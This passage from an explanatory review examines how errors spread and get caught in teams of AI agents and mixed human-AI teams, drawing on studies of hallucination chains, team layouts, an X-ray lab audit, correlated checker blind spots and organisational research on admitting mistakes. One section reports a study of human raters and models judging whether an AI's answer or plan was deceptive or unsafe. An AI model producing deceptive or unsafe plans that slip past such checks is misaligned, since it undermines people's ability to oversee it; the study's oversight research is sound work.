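In both star frameworks, errors that started at the hub reached 100 percent, while errors that started at a worker reached 9.7 percent in LangGraph and 15.9 percent in CrewAI. If these percentages are average coverage in teams of four, the worker figures are surprisingly low, because one worker with the error would already make up 25 percent of the team. In many runs, the worker with the notice may not have used it, or the hub may never have given that worker a turn.

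The spread equation does not predict such a large gap. With the fitted $\beta$ of 0.67 and no recovery, a hub that keeps reading a mistaken worker would almost certainly adopt the error within five rounds and then pass it to everyone else. The hubs must have been much harder to mislead than the workers, or have read them less often, and a single $\beta$ for the whole team doesn't capture this difference.

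### Errors that shrink along a chain

Some chains of agents change the errors they pass on. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics ranging from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent read the original prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split the answers into single claims and gave each answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1, which combined a comparison with reference facts and a language model's assessment.

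In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, and factual accuracy from 0.789 to 0.769. In the two-agent chains, the score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 and accuracy from 0.795 to 0.790.

The hallucination score and accuracy can fall together because agents sometimes delete claims instead of correcting them. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2 percent of them, weakened 19.4 percent and deleted 11.4 percent. Another 21.3 percent were hallucinations that survived, and 7.3 percent became worse. A further 3.8 percent had been right until the next agent distorted or removed them. Deleting a doubtful sentence improves the hallucination score just as correcting it does, but it may also remove a fact from the answer.

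Part of the improvement probably comes from the choice of models. GPT-5.3's average score over all its answers was 0.418, exactly the average of the two first-agent scores, and LLaMA-3-70B's average was the same as the third agent's score. GPT-5.3 evidently always went first in these chains and LLaMA always third, so the final agent may have been a model that writes fewer unsupported claims anyway. A separate comparison of six model orders helps to distinguish the effect of the model from the effect of reading earlier drafts. With GPT-5.3 last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, still well below the 0.418 it had when it went first. With LLaMA last, the score was 0.263 or 0.271. Reading earlier drafts seems to have helped, but by less than the full drop in the headline scores.

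Some of that help may not need a second agent. When one model revised its own answer, the score was 0.371, compared with 0.417 for an unrevised answer.

The recovery figures above come from errors that the agents made themselves, so they are harder to compare with the false notice, which was planted. The study's design also includes runs with planted errors and chains of five and seven agents, but the paper doesn't report separate results for either.

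### Why one team amplifies what another corrects

The two sets of results are compatible. Xie and colleagues counted the agents that relied on a single claim, whereas Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over every claim in an answer. A team could correct a third of its unsupported claims at each step and still pass on the one false claim in its instructions. The agents in the two studies also had different chances of noticing a mistake. A language model can check a sentence about photosynthesis against what it learned in training, but it can't use general knowledge to check whether a company has moved its data.

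Team structures also differ in whether they contain loops. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, had six agents answer 1,317 general-knowledge questions and reread each other's answers over five rounds. Hallucinations grew, with an amplification factor of 1.34 (any value above 1 means growth). In networks with a few highly connected agents, or hubs, the factor was 1.45. The reproduction number, which in epidemiology is the average number of new cases that each case causes, was 1.08 overall and 1.21 in the networks with hubs.

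In Jamshidi's model, an agent is more likely to adopt a claim when the source is more confident, the link between the two agents is stronger, and their answers differ less. Rereading could make a mistaken claim more likely to be adopted, because each time the agents repeat it to each other, they may express it more confidently and disagree about it less. This cannot happen in a one-way chain, where an agent never gets its own mistake back from a colleague. However, the chain study and the rereading study used different questions and measures, so the layout may not fully explain why their results differ.

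### Hubs that check

A hub can spread an error to everyone, but it can also be the one place where somebody compares the workers' answers. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested both effects with 260 combinations of model, task and layout. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, planning and software repair. In the independent layout, agents worked alone and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the decentralised layout, all agents debated with each other. In the centralised layout, agents reported to an orchestrator that checked their work. The hybrid layout kept the orchestrator but also allowed some direct exchange between workers.

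| Layout | Tasks solved | Error amplification | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |

The third column is Kim and colleagues' estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the amount of text in the execution logs. It does not mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes. The last column, calculated from the share of tasks solved, shows a much smaller effect. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3. Once they had accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency and the number of tools, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance.

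Also, the figure for independent agents reflects mistakes that went into the final product unchecked, not contagion. These agents never read each other's work, so no error could pass between them.

The breakdown by type of error is more useful for choosing a layout. Single agents left out necessary context in 15.8 to 25.2 percent of cases, compared with 8.3 percent for centralised teams and 24.1 percent for independent ones. Numerical drift, such as accumulated rounding and unit mistakes, was 20.9 to 24.1 percent for single agents, 18.3 percent for centralised and decentralised teams, and 26.4 percent for the hybrid. The hybrid's extra channels gave its agents more opportunities to correct each other but also to misunderstand each other. It had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for teams coordinated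 only by an orchestrator.

Whether a hub helps also depends on the task. Centralised teams solved 63 percent of the financial tasks, where agents could research separate questions in parallel, compared with 35 percent for a single agent. On planning tasks, where each step depended on the one before, they solved 28 percent, compared with 57 percent for a single agent. The hub's checking did not make up for the harm done by dividing such sequential work among agents.

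A central checker protects best against errors that start with the workers. But if the checker itself is wrong, as in the tests with the false notice, this layout spreads the error fastest to everyone who depends on it.

### Predicting spread from single agents

Averages by layout are not enough for a manager choosing between two specific teams. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore measure how each agent responds to an error and use these responses to predict the effect on the team. They run the same question twice, once normally and once with an error in the input. A separate language model then scores how much each agent's input and output changed between the two runs for four kinds of problem: factual errors, hallucination, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance.

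The method, called REPA, describes each agent $v$ by two tables of coefficients:

$$\mathbf{x}_v^{\text{in}} = A_v\,\mathbf{f}_v, \qquad \mathbf{x}_v^{\text{out}} = M_v\,\mathbf{x}_v^{\text{in}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{f}_v$ contains the changes that arrive from the original source and from other agents, and $A_v$ estimates how much of them ends up in the agent's input. The table $M_v$ estimates how much of the change in the input reappears in the output. Its entries are small for an agent that corrects most of the errors it receives. If an agent turns a factual error into an unsupported conclusion, the entry linking those two kinds of problem is large.

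REPA predicts a team's outcome by going through the agents in the order they act and feeding each predicted output into the next agent. If the first agent passes on 80 percent of a change and the second passes on half of what it receives, 40 percent of the change reaches the end. If the second agent also reads the faulty source directly, that route contributes to the outcome as well. When agents work in several rounds, REPA treats every turn as a separate step.

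Yu and colleagues tested the predictions with three Qwen models and six team structures, on questions they had not used for the estimates. The predictions, which used only the size of the initial change and the structure of the team, had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, where 1 would mean that REPA put all the conditions in the right order. A direct regression from the initial error to the final one, which ignored the steps in between, reached 0.47. Across ten subject areas, REPA's rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. But REPA was hardly better than the regression at predicting the size of the final change, with an average error of 0.23 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method looks useful for deciding which team is more vulnerable, but not for estimating how much damage an error would do.

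Its accuracy also depends on the model that does the scoring. In a check against two stronger models, the scorer's agreement was 0.87 (1 is perfect) for factual errors but only 0.60 for hallucination. The predictions are based on an earlier scoring procedure, which this check did not cover.

Measuring each agent also helps find the source of a problem. An agent's output can change a lot just because its input was wrong, so REPA subtracts the part of the decline caused by its input. When the researchers disabled one agent's function, REPA identified the right agent 77 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for choosing the agent with the largest change.

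Who received the error made the largest difference in these experiments. Average accuracy across the six team layouts fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when a factual error went to every agent through the shared input, but by only about 2 to 4 points when it went to a single agent. Extra agents offer little protection if they all start from the same faulty input.

### Adding a person to the equation

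Nobody in these experiments measured $\beta$ or $\delta$ for a human member. The spread equation can still include a person if each link gets its own $\beta_{ij}$ and each contributor its own $\delta_i$. Suppose a person is the hub of a star with four agents, and let $\beta_{\text{in}}$ be the chance that the person adopts an error from an agent and $\beta_{\text{out}}$ the chance that an agent adopts one from the person. The term $\beta\rho(A)$ then becomes

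$$\sqrt{4\,\beta_{\text{in}}\,\beta_{\text{out}}}.$$

If both chances are 0.67, as in the fitted star, the result is 1.34. The online workers studied by Beck and colleagues give a rough idea of how selective a person might be. They let through 18 percent of the garbled values but 69 percent of the values that broke a reporting rule. With $\beta_{\text{in}}$ at 0.18, the term falls to 0.69, low enough for a high recovery rate to outweigh it. With $\beta_{\text{in}}$ at 0.69, it is 1.36, and the person is no better a filter than an agent. These figures combine unrelated experiments, so they only illustrate the principle that a human hub would protect the team mainly from the errors that people are good at spotting.

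Selectivity doesn't help when the error starts with the person. With $\beta_{\text{out}}$ at 0.67, a mistake by the human hub would reach an average of 2.7 of the four agents in the next round.

How a slow person affects the spread of an error depends on whether the agents can communicate without that person. In a star with the person at the hub, the agents can't, so a person who responds only every tenth round delays the error along with all the useful work. In a mesh, the agents keep exchanging messages and may all have adopted the error before the person reads anything. The person then hears the same wrong figure from four agents. If each message independently has an 18 percent chance of convincing the person, the chance that at least one does is 55 percent.

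## Who notices errors in a mixed team

A person who hears the same wrong figure from four agents may also be the one who notices the error. It is hard to know how often this happens without following real errors through a real team. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues follow the errors of one scientist and a team of AI agents, who ran three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory over more than 50 active hours.

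The experiments mainly mapped how tiny rod-shaped crystals pack together in a film. The team measured one spot on the sample, analyzed the scattered X-rays, chose the next spot and repeated. The scientist set the goals in ordinary language, and a lead agent turned them into tasks for four specialist agents. The specialists operated the instrument, analyzed the data, chose the spots to measure and drew live plots. All the agents ran mainly on Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

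### Tracing a correction

Luthra and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit the 4,794 messages in the team's transcripts. First, two raters (the same model with differently worded prompts) labelled the purpose of each message without seeing who had sent it. Two separate passes then went through the promising messages and listed the corrections. A correction found by only one pass counted only if two of three further checks confirmed it. The audit then linked each correction to the message with the wrong claim, the message in which someone first caught the problem, and the message that reported the repair. Each link also needed two votes out of three.

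The audit identified 392 corrections. Because one model had done all the labelling and checking, the researchers asked a person and two OpenAI models to judge the chains of messages behind the corrections. A chain passed only if every link was right, including who got the credit. The person accepted 18 of 21 sampled chains, and the two models accepted 84 and 79 percent of all 392. The audit had found that 59 to 68 percent of corrections, depending on the session, involved two or more participants, compared with 58 to 70 percent of those that both models accepted.

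Agreement on individual chains was weaker. Each model gave the same verdict as the person on 16 of the 21 chains, about what we would expect by chance from raters who accept most chains. The two models agreed with each other on 350 of the 392, compared with about 274 expected by chance. The overall shares are therefore more trustworthy than the account of any single error. These checks also started from corrections the audit had already found, so they are little help in judging how many it missed.

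### Who caught whose errors

The table adds up the three sessions.

| Introduced by | Errors | Caught by scientist | Caught by lead agent | Caught by a specialist agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 2 | 14 | 5 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 27 | 88 | 75 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 26 | 66 | 53 |
| Not identified | 36 | 2 | 8 | 26 |
| Total | 392 | 57 | 176 | 159 |

The lead agent introduced 45 to 61 percent of the errors in each session and caught 41 to 48 percent. It also sent about 70 percent of the messages, so it had the most opportunities to do both.

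The scientist caught 20, 9 and 18 percent of the errors in the three sessions, or 18, 8 and 18 percent excluding the scientist's own errors. The share fell in the second session mainly because the specialists' catches rose from 29 to 82, while the scientist's fell only from 17 to 14. In that session the lead agent had a context window a fifth of the usual size, and the software condensed its contents 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other sessions. Luthra and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the shift, and note that the specialists corrected many of the lead agent's statements about their own programs.

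The audit credits whoever caught an error first, so the agents may have received credit for errors that the scientist would have noticed an hour later. The scientist's catches are more informative, because 53 of them were agents' errors that no agent had yet reported. The scientist made these catches while writing less than 1 percent of the text.

At least two AI agents took part in 182 of the 248 corrections that involved two or more participants, so the share of such corrections is not mainly a measure of cooperation between people and AI. The same participant introduced, caught and repaired the error in only 7 to 13 percent of all cases.

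Between 32 and 41 percent of the corrections needed only a clarification, because the mistake was in a statement, such as a wrong diagnosis or a misread result, and not in the code or settings. The scientist made only one repair in the three sessions, to the program that connected the agents to the instrument. For 12 errors that needed a repair, the messages contain no report of one.

### A setting that had no effect

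In the third session, the minimum distance between measurements was supposed to be 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting had this value. The scientist then noticed on a live plot that the measured positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The agent that chose positions found and corrected the fault in its program.

The lead agent and the scientist had checked different things. The lead agent compared the setting with the request and found that they matched, while the scientist compared the measurements with what the setting should have produced. The lead agent's check failed for the same reason as a comparison of the wholesaler's summary with the file.

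An agent could have found this error too. The programs exchanged the position of every measurement, so a few lines of code could have calculated the smallest distance between any two. The hard part was thinking of the check before anyone knew the setting could fail. Luthra and colleagues recommend automating operational checks like this where possible and leaving people to judge what the results mean.

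### Plots, logs and slips

The scientist caught other errors in a similar way, by seeing that a result made no sense, and the agents then found the cause by reading code and logs. The scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards regions with one type of crystal packing when the goal was to map the other. The lead agent and the position-choosing agent traced this to a bias in how the program selected points. The scientist also noticed an implausible crystal orientation, which the lead agent traced to a wrong image.

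Agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 errors. Besides the value that was off by a factor of ten, the scientist gave the wrong data folder, which the lead agent corrected, and an inaccurate distance between sample and detector, which the analysis agent caught using calibration data. The scientist also said that the team had not collected data yet, when the files were already on the disk. An agent can easily check such statements against a file, whereas a person in the middle of an experiment tends to rely on memory.

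The division is not strict, because agents can also inspect plots. In another case, the scientist noticed an extra peak in one measurement. The analysis agent's first script missed it, but the agent then looked at a plot, saw roughly where the peak was, and wrote a second script to locate it.

A much larger sample from software development shows a similar difference in what people and AI look for. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 proposed changes to the files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. Incomplete or factually wrong content made up 24.6 percent of the concerns that people raised, but only 5.4 percent of those that AI reviewers raised. Surface structure made up 2.8 percent of people's concerns and 19.0 percent of the AI reviewers' concerns. When three coding agents reviewed 446 of the changes with access to the whole project,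 they found only 1.3 to 3.9 percent of the known concerns. This test gave the agents no credit for finding real problems that the original reviewers had missed, so it is a better measure of how much the two kinds of review differ than of which is more useful.

Every agent on the project reads these files, so mistakes in them can spread as widely as the false notice in the tests by Xie and colleagues. Yang and colleagues found that no one substantively reviewed about 72 percent of the changes.

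### The errors nobody caught

An audit that starts from corrections leaves out every error that went unnoticed. The scientist caught 57 errors, but the total may have been 400 or 800, so nobody can calculate a detection rate for the scientist or the agents.

In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) searched for both repaired and unrepaired errors, but only in teams of AI agents, most of them older models. Of 3,044 local errors, 17.6 percent stayed unrepaired and entered later work. Other agents in non-managing roles repaired 1.4 percent, while manager or planner agents dealt with 9.8 percent. The search missed some errors. Two people who rechecked 45 of the execution records found 21 more, of which only five were found by both.

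How researchers define an error can also determine who seems to catch it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Of the problems that were visibly resolved, 91.5 percent were resolved only after the developer objected, and agents corrected only 3 percent on their own. But the study counted a problem only if the developer had objected or corrected something, so an error that an agent fixed quietly was unlikely to be included. In the X-ray team, where the audit also covered messages between agents, participants caught 129 of the 392 errors (33 percent) themselves. This higher share does not necessarily mean that the X-ray agents were better at catching errors.

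The X-ray paper and its appendix do not report how long it took to detect errors, the step that accounted for 72 of the 74 hours of delay at the wholesaler. They do report that agents first edited the code a median of 3 to 4 minutes after the scientist made a decision, and that the first new measurement came a median of 22 minutes after the scientist requested a change to the running experiment. Repairing errors may have been about as quick.

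The findings also come from one scientist using one instrument and one agent platform. Someone with less experience of X-ray data might have seen nothing wrong with the grid in the same plot.

### Why extra checkers help less than expected

If a team worries about missed errors, the obvious remedy is to add another checker. But checkers' misses are rarely independent, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose $p_t$ is the chance that a checker gets case $t$ wrong, and that $n$ checkers work separately. Then

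$$\Pr[\text{all } n \text{ wrong}] = \mathbb{E}[p_t^{\,n}] \ge \bigl(\mathbb{E}[p_t]\bigr)^n,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all cases. The right-hand side is what independence predicts. If every error has a 10 percent chance of escaping each checker, three checkers together miss 0.1 percent. But if a tenth of the errors are invisible to everyone and the rest are obvious, each checker still misses 10 percent, and so do all three together.

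In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) measured how close AI models come to this second case. The models read the opening rounds of 250 games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, and had to work out which of two hint conventions each player used. The table covers the players the models had some evidence about.

| Three observers | One wrong | All three wrong | Predicted if independent | Worth in independent observers |
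|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Copies of Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% | 1.11 |
| Different Claude models | 17% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.48 |

The last column is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\ln \Pr[\text{all wrong}]}{\ln \Pr[\text{one wrong}]},$$

the number of independent observers with the same accuracy that would all fail as rarely. Opus 5.5 made about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but three copies of it failed together more than half as often. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player, three others did too 78 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. Letting Opus reason for 13 times as long did not help. Mixing models did help a little, even though the mixed team was less accurate on average than Opus. The task had only two possible answers and often thin evidence, so the exact numbers may not apply to checking code or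 reports.

People also share blind spots. Beaumaster and Schrater found in three existing data sets that three people were all wrong more often than they would be if their errors were independent. This happened 39 times as often as expected when people labelled small images, and 2.7 times as often when they recognised emotions in video clips or forecast world events. Forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 15 percent more often than forecasters on different teams. Sharing the same training made no such difference. Team membership may not have been random, but the result is a reason to let checkers form their own view before they see anyone else's.

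Larger panels of AI models run into the same limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. For $k$ judges with an average correlation $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

which gives 2.18 for this panel. This measure is based on pairs of judges, so it isn't directly comparable with the Hanabi figures. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would never be worth more than about 2.6 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) arrives at 3.51 independent judges for a panel of ten, and finds that changing the model family or the style of the prompt does not remove the shared errors.

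### A person as the second checker

These studies measure people and models separately, so they don't show how much human and model blind spots overlap. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,957 questions, many of which required judging whether an AI's answer or plan was deceptive, unsafe or wrong. The human answer to each question was the most common one among a committee of three raters. The correlation between errors was 0.41 for the committee and a model, and 0.60 for two different models. By the formula above, the committee and a model are worth 1.42 independent votes, and two models are worth 1.25. A single person might add less than the committee.

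On 12.7 percent of all questions, the human committees were right and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong. Someone who always knew which side to trust could have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3 percent to 78.0 percent. The rules that Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between the two did slightly worse on average than the better side alone. When raters saw candidate answers from the model, the committees were right on only 20.6 percent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7 percent when raters did not see them. This comparison was not a randomised experiment, but it fits the earlier evidence that people often accept wrong AI suggestions.

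The X-ray team had an advantage over these raters. When the scientist objected to the grid, an agent could open the program and find out who was right, so nobody had to choose between two answers.

Reviews of scientific papers also suggest that people and AI can complement each other. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviewers' criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. About 26 percent of the AI reviewers' points had not been raised by any human reviewer. The overlap between reviewers was 21.0 percent for pairs of AI reviewers and 3.1 percent for pairs of people. Part of this gap may come from the instructions, which limited each AI reviewer to five points and may have led them all to choose the most obvious ones.

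Overlap varies so much between tasks that a team would have to measure it on its own work. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that hospitals do this with their own cases before introducing an AI model as a second check on clinicians. The wholesaler could do something similar by giving the same set of old, known errors to its staff and its agents separately and counting the ones both miss.

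## What organisational research says about admitting errors early

Knowing which errors its people and agents both miss would help the wholesaler detect mistakes, but a person who notices one still has to tell somebody. Organisational researchers have studied for decades why some people do so at once while others wait or say nothing. Their research covers all-human teams, mostly in hospitals, companies and the armed forces, so the findings apply to the human members of a mixed team. Separate, much newer experiments test whether AI agents admit errors.

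This research provides stronger evidence for being open about errors than for admitting them quickly. Most studies rely on people's reports of how freely their colleagues discuss mistakes. Hardly any measure the time between noticing an error and telling someone, which is the middle term, $d_{\text{tell}}$, of the correction delay.

### Organisations with few accidents

In *Whatever your job is, we are all about doing that thing super well*, Knox, Way and Haslam (2025) describe a high-reliability organisation as one that has few major accidents despite a complex environment that would lead us to expect many. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are the usual examples. The organisational theorists Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe described five habits of such organisations, three of which directly concern how people handle errors. Members treat even small failures as problems that need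 attention, the people who know most about a problem can contribute whatever their rank, and the organisation prepares to recover quickly from the failures that happen anyway. The other two habits are a reluctance to simplify and a close awareness of current operations.

In principle, these habits shorten every part of the correction delay. Someone who takes small failures seriously will report a slip before it does damage, and a junior employee who understands the problem can act without first persuading a superior. At the wholesaler, the colleague in accounts needed two hours to tell the clerk about the wrong figure. With the authority to pause the stock order, that colleague could have acted straight away.

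Researchers have not measured how much time the habits save. Knox and colleagues say the literature mostly catalogues the practices and does less to explain how organisations create and maintain them. Their own study consists of 25 interviews with 24 serving or retired members of Australian fast-jet units. Such interviews can show how people in elite units understand their work, but not whether less reliable units behave differently. Researchers also choose these organisations because, by definition, they have few accidents. To find out whether the habits prevent accidents, they would need to look for the same habits in comparable organisations that have many accidents.

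The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a more basic objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some technologies are so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and so tightly coupled that one step follows another with almost no slack. A failure can then spread before the operators understand it, so serious accidents will happen occasionally even if the staff are careful and honest.

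Perrow's point can be expressed with the correction delay $D$. A correction protects a later step only if

$$D < T,$$

where $T$ is the time between the error and that step. The habits of high-reliability organisations reduce $D$, but in a tightly coupled system $T$ may be shorter than any delay a team could achieve, like the single minute between the clerk's slip and the first agent's summary.

Perrow had nuclear and chemical plants in mind, but fast AI agents make ordinary office work more tightly coupled too. Encouraging people to admit errors does little good if the consequences always come before anyone can report them. An organisation can restore some slack, for example by holding every purchase order for an hour before sending it.

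### Why better-led units reported more errors

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) is a hospital study that provides evidence on who reports errors, and under what kind of leader. It opens with a patient recovering from heart surgery. An evening nurse noticed a bag of lidocaine hanging where there should have been heparin, a different drug. The patient had arrived more than 24 hours earlier, and at least six health professionals had been responsible for the patient's care between the prescription and the discovery. Edmondson wanted to know whether some teams catch such mistakes better than others. She expected units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer drug errors, but she found the opposite.

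She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. Over six months, medical investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential written reports. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit. The investigators found more errors in the units with better ratings. The rate of detected errors correlated at 0.74 with both the nurse manager's coaching and the quality of relationships in the unit, and at 0.76 with how well members thought the unit performed.

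The explanation Edmondson proposes is that the investigators could count only the errors that came to light. If $E$ is the number of errors a unit makes and $p$ is the share that comes to light, the recorded number is

$$R = pE.$$

Suppose one unit makes 20 errors per thousand patient days and records 15 percent of them, while another makes 10 and records 80 percent. The first unit will have 3 recorded errors and the second will have 8, so the safer unit will look more than twice as dangerous. Recorded rates in the study ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Either some units made ten times as many errors as others, or the share of errors recorded, $p$, differed a great deal, or both.

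Several details suggest that $p$ did differ. For errors known only because someone volunteered them, the correlation with the manager's coaching was 0.79. For errors that also turned up in the charts, where detection depends less on anyone's willingness to speak, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error were unrelated to the unit characteristics Edmondson tested. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error data, ranked the units by how openly their members discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit.

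With only eight units, chance could easily produce the gap between 0.79 and 0.31. The survey's direct measure of willingness to report correlated with the error rate at only 0.55, which was not significant either. Edmondson also says that her data cannot separate the errors people made from the errors that were discovered. The study is therefore not evidence that open units make fewer mistakes, although they may.

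Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* describes how the units differed. In the punitive ones, a nurse who had made a mistake reported being "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad". In the more open ones, nurse managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes with the staff. Edmondson's later work developed this contrast into the idea of psychological safety, the belief that one can admit a mistake, question a superior or take other interpersonal risks without suffering for it.

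The study shows that a manager who rewards the team with the fewest error reports may be rewarding it for not reporting errors. Comparing teams is even harder when some include AI agents, because an agent that logs every discrepancy raises $p$ and makes its team look worse than one without such an agent. The results are less informative about speed, because the investigators recorded only whether an error came to light during the six months. A nurse who reported an error within five minutes counted the same as one who reported it a week later.

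### Firms that discuss their errors

If openness helps organisations catch errors sooner, it might also improve their performance. *Organizational Error Management Culture and Its Impact on Performance* (van Dyck, Frese and colleagues, 2005) reports two surveys that looked for this link in 65 Dutch and 47 German companies, most of them medium-sized. Error management culture here means shared practices such as talking about errors, helping colleagues who have made one, and detecting and repairing errors quickly. Managers rated their company on 17 statements about these practices, and the researchers compared each company's average rating with its performance.

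| Companies | Measure of performance | Number | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | Goals achieved, as rated by managers | 65 | 0.42 |
| Dutch | Index of financial health | 25 | 0.51 |
| German | Goals achieved, as rated by managers | 47 | 0.58 |
| German | Return on assets in 1998 | 47 | 0.27 |

The coefficients show how many standard deviations performance rises for each standard deviation increase in error management culture, after accounting for company size and industry. The German figures also account for profitability in 1997. All four coefficients are statistically significant. Van Dyck and colleagues calculate that improving the culture by one standard deviation would raise a typical German manufacturer's return on assets from 7.7 to 10 percent.

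That calculation assumes that the culture causes the profits, but successful companies may find it easier to be relaxed about mistakes. Accounting for the previous year's profits only partly solves this problem, because the managers completed the survey in autumn 1998, late in the year whose profits it was supposed to predict. For the ratings of goal achievement, the same managers judged both the culture and the success, and someone who is pleased with the company may rate everything highly. Only 22 percent of the Dutch companies and 17 percent of the German ones provided enough answers to be included.

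Speed is central to the theory behind the surveys, since van Dyck and colleagues expect open communication to bring errors to light sooner. Yet only one of the 17 statements is about speed, "When an error is made, it is corrected right away", and responses to it are averaged with the rest. A company could therefore score well by analyzing its mistakes thoroughly a month after they happened. The researchers also did not measure the steps that are supposed to connect culture with profit, including better control of the damage.

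The Dutch survey also measured the opposite attitude, error aversion, with statements about fear of errors and the advantages of covering them up. Error aversion had no significant relationship with either measure of performance. This result counts somewhat against the view that concealing errors harms performance, but the scale combined fear of errors with concealment. An employee may feel stressed by errors because of high personal standards and still report every one of them.

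Later surveys of this kind are often even further removed from actual errors. Zhang and Song (2020), in *Multi-Level Effects of Humble Leadership on Employees' Work Well-Being*, surveyed 221 employees of 12 Chinese companies and found that teams whose leaders admitted their own limits and mistakes had a better error climate and greater well-being. The survey recorded employees' opinions of their leader, their team and their own well-being, but not actual errors or how long people took to mention them.

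### Training people to make mistakes

Experiments can avoid the question of whether profits lead to openness or openness leads to profits, because the researchers decide who learns which attitude to errors. The largest group of experiments tests error management training, in which people explore a task with little guidance while the trainer encourages them to make mistakes and learn from them. A typical instruction is "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" Other training methods give step-by-step instructions to prevent errors, or let people explore without comment on errors.

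Keith and Frese (2008), in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. People who had received error management training performed 0.44 standard deviations better on average than the comparison group, so a typical person with this training outperformed about 67 percent of that group. There was no significant difference during the training itself, but on later tests the advantage was 0.56 standard deviations. The advantage was larger on tasks that needed a new solution (0.80) than on tasks similar to the training tasks (0.20).

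Much of the benefit seems to come from exploring, and a smaller part from being told that errors are welcome. When both groups explored freely and only one heard this message, the advantage fell to 0.19, which was still significant. Adding a few encouraging sentences takes almost no effort.

These are good experiments on learning, but they barely address admitting errors. Twenty-one of the 24 studies taught people to use software or search databases, and in all but two the participants worked alone. They had no colleague to tell, no reputation to protect and nobody waiting for their output. The training may make people calmer when something goes wrong, which could plausibly help them admit errors, but the studies did not test this.

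The training's advantage also varied with how clearly the task showed errors. It was 0.56 for tasks with clear feedback, such as a table that appears in the wrong place on the screen, and was not significant for tasks with unclear feedback. The difference between the two groups of studies could be due to chance. If it is real, it matters for people who work with AI agents, because a reader gets no such signal from a fluent summary with a wrong number in it.

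### Creating an open team in an hour

Klamar and colleagues addressed the question more directly by trying to create an error management culture in new teams of people. In their first experiment, 46 small teams of students ranked 15 pieces of equipment by their importance for survival on the moon, and then did the same for survival at sea. The researchers told half of the teams to make errors and learn from them, and the other half to avoid errors. The teams wrote the main principles of their instructions on a flipchart.

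The instructions changed how people described their team. On a scale from 1 to 5, teams given permission to make errors rated their error culture at 3.84 after the first task, compared with 3.16 for the other teams. The rankings produced by the teams with permission were slightly closer to the experts' solution on the first task and slightly further from it on the second, but neither difference was meaningful.

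In the second experiment, 128 online teams had 20 minutes to write a marketing plan by chat. Again there was no direct effect of error culture on the quality of the work, but Klamar and colleagues found an indirect one through communication. Compared with instructions to avoid errors, the full error management instructions raised the perceived culture by 0.40 standard deviations. One standard deviation of culture went with 0.24 more communication, and one standard deviation of communication went with 0.43 higher quality. Multiplying the three links gives

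$$0.40 \times 0.24 \times 0.43 \approx 0.04,$$

a very small effect. Only the first link comes from random assignment. The other two are correlations, and talkative teams may differ from quiet ones in many ways.

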